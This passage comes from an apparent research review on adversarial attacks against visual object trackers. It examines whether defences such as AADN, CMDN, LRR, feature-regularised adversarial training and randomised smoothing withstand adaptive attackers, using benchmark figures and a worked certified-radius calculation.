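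That may well be what happened, but it only explains why the attack failed and gives little reason to trust the defence. Someone who knew about AADN would change the rule for reusing noise, or go back to the ordinary attack. The high scores are therefore not evidence that AADN withstands an informed attacker who works without gradients.

The retrained generators are better tests, but a generator must produce its perturbation in one pass, whereas RTAA corrects its perturbation over ten steps on every frame. In Chen and colleagues' tests on OTB100, RTAA lowered the undefended SiamRPN++'s precision to 32.7%, compared with 47.2% under CSA. An attacker could aim RTAA at AADN, since AADN is an ordinary U-Net and the attacker can compute gradients through it, but the AADN paper doesn't test this. The 46.1% success under retrained CSA is therefore best read as an upper limit on the defended tracker's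 success against an attacker who knows about AADN.

### Is CMDN really that robust?

CMDN appears to withstand attackers who know about it. Its success under the adaptive versions of CSA and Ad2Attack is at most 1.7 points lower than under the ordinary versions on OTB100, and at most 2.4 points lower on UAV123. When adaptive CSA alters both inputs, CMDN's success is 61.6% on OTB100 and 55.0% on UAV123, compared with 40.3% and 47.6% for AADN.

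Some of this advantage may arise because CMDN predicts each patch from other parts of the image. A perturbation can then affect the prediction only through the visible patches around it, which could make a damaging perturbation harder to produce.

The defence could also just make a successful attack harder to find, and there are hints of this in the VOT2018 results. Without a defence, CSA on the search region does more damage than the IoU attack, leaving an EAO of 0.073 against 0.129. With CMDN, the IoU attack does more damage, leaving an EAO of 0.195 against 0.250 for adaptive CSA, even though CSA's training can use gradients and the IoU attack cannot. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one among the signs of misleading gradients.

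The sign isn't conclusive here because the IoU attack searches separately on each frame, while CSA relies on what its generator learned beforehand, and the two attacks use different amounts of noise. On UAV123, adaptive CSA is still slightly more damaging than the adaptive IoU attack. But the adaptive IoU attack again does less harm than the ordinary one on every benchmark, so CMDN's tests share at least one weakness with AADN's. A gradient attack with many steps per frame, run through CMDN and the tracker together, would be much more informative.

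When Gebremedhin and colleagues recomputed their first-frame attack against a defended version of SAM 2, the defence barely helped. This result is a reason for caution. The tracker and defence are very different from CMDN's, but the attack optimised its perturbation directly.

### LRR and the dual-level network

Chen and colleagues ran RTAA, SPARK, CSA and the IoU attack from released code. They describe the attacks as working on the tracker and mention no step that adapts them to LRR. For CSA, the lack of adaptation is certain, because they used the generator that its creators had already trained. LRR's precision scores of 85% to 89% on OTB100 therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about LRR or doesn't adapt to it.

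An attacker who wanted to adapt to the defence could use the public code and trained model. LRR picks its word once per video, and gradients can pass through the rest of its network calculations. Shifting the sampling positions might hinder a perturbation computed for the original positions, but an attacker can predict the shifts with the same network that LRR uses.

Jia and colleagues tested LRR and their own dual-level network, again with attacks that appear to target only the tracker. Their results show that LRR can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it. When they used TAP against SiamAPN on UAVDT, LRR raised precision only from 23.1% to 26.4%, compared with 70.8% on clean video. An attacker who knew about LRR could at least choose TAP.

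The dual-level network did much better in that test, at 64.8%, but its training data included TAP and two of the other three test attacks. That makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar attacks, let alone adaptive ones. The network is another U-Net, so retraining the CSA or Ad2Attack generator against it would be a straightforward first check.

### Changing the tracker itself

Wu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*, count poor performance against adaptive attacks and the time added by preprocessing among the weaknesses of existing tracker defences. Unlike their earlier work on AADN and CMDN, their new method retrains the tracker instead of preprocessing its input.

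They observed that a perturbation makes the features of an attacked image diverge from those of the clean one at several scales in the network. Their training therefore adds a loss that pulls the two sets of features together. In a simple form, such a loss is

L = L_track + λ · Σ ‖φ_i(x + δ) − φ_i(x)‖²,

where L_track is the usual tracking loss, φ_i gives the features at scale i, and λ sets the balance. The second term is nearly the quantity that a feature-level attack such as TAP tries to increase. The training also accounts for the fact that a tracker has two input images, either of which an attacker may alter.

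Retraining makes it easier to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, because the defence is in the weights and any gradients computed from the retrained tracker take it into account. Retraining also adds no time per frame. The abstract reports the best results so far under adaptive attack, limited loss on clean video and better transfer to other kinds of tracker than existing defences, but gives no figures.

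Chen and colleagues' comparison of LRR with fine-tuned trackers was probably uneven, because RTAA and SPARK could adapt only to the fine-tuned weights. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training outperformed diffusion purification under the more demanding attack. Something similar could happen with trackers, although nobody has shown that it does.

### Random noise and certified defences

Random noise is another way to make a defence less predictable. Bouzidi and colleagues' noise filter recovered about two-thirds of what the MOTRv2 tracker had lost to flooding. They explain that noise disturbs the precise alignment of the perturbation. But an attacker who expects the noise can use EOT to average over it and look for a perturbation that works under most random draws.

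A certified defence offers more, because it comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, however much the attacker knows. The best-known method for classifiers is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability p, greater than one half, no perturbation smaller than

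R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

The guarantee covers only much smaller changes than the usual attacks on trackers make. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of σ = 0.25 (about 64 brightness levels) and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. An attack that changes all 195,075 values of a search region by 10 levels out of 255 has a size of 17.3, about 30 times R. Establishing p = 0.99 with 95% confidence also takes at least 299 runs, or nearly five seconds per frame at 16 milliseconds per run.

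In tracking, a certificate for a box could at best guarantee that its edges stay within some range. The next crop could then start anywhere in that range, so the guarantee would weaken from frame to frame unless the proof covered the whole feedback loop. AADN, CMDN, LRR and the dual-level network have no certificate, and adding noise to a frame once, as Bouzidi and colleagues did, doesn't provide one either.

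### Would a real attacker know about the defence?

A defender could argue that these tests assume the attacker knows too much. Drone makers don't publish their tracking software, and an attacker with a downloaded CSA generator may never learn what defence the tracker uses. The scores from non-adaptive tests are a fair estimate of protection against that attacker. Even in AADN's worst adaptive CSA result on OTB100, the tracker did better with the defence than without it.

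But the reply fits badly with the attacks in most of the tables. RTAA and SPARK need the tracker's weights, and in Chen and colleagues' tests they alter the search region after the tracker has cropped it. An attacker who can do that already has access to the tracking software, where the defence also runs, and is unlikely to know every weight of the tracker but nothing about the defence. Anyone who buys the same drone to reverse-engineer its tracker can study the defence as well.

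An attacker may also need only partial knowledge of the defence. One who suspects that a drone smooths its frames can favour coarse patterns, which survive averaging better than fine ones. An attacker can also train a generator against several public defences and hope that its attacks transfer to the drone's. FlyTrap's weak transfer between trackers suggests that this would often fail, but the attacker can try repeatedly.

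A slow defence does not necessarily protect live video. A version of RTAA adapted to LRR could attack fewer than two frames per second, because ten gradient steps through LRR and SiamRPN++ would take at least 550 milliseconds per frame, with both networks running at each step. A generator is trained in advance, so it does not need gradient steps during the attack. CSA's generator takes about 4 milliseconds per frame, and retraining it against a defence would not change that time.
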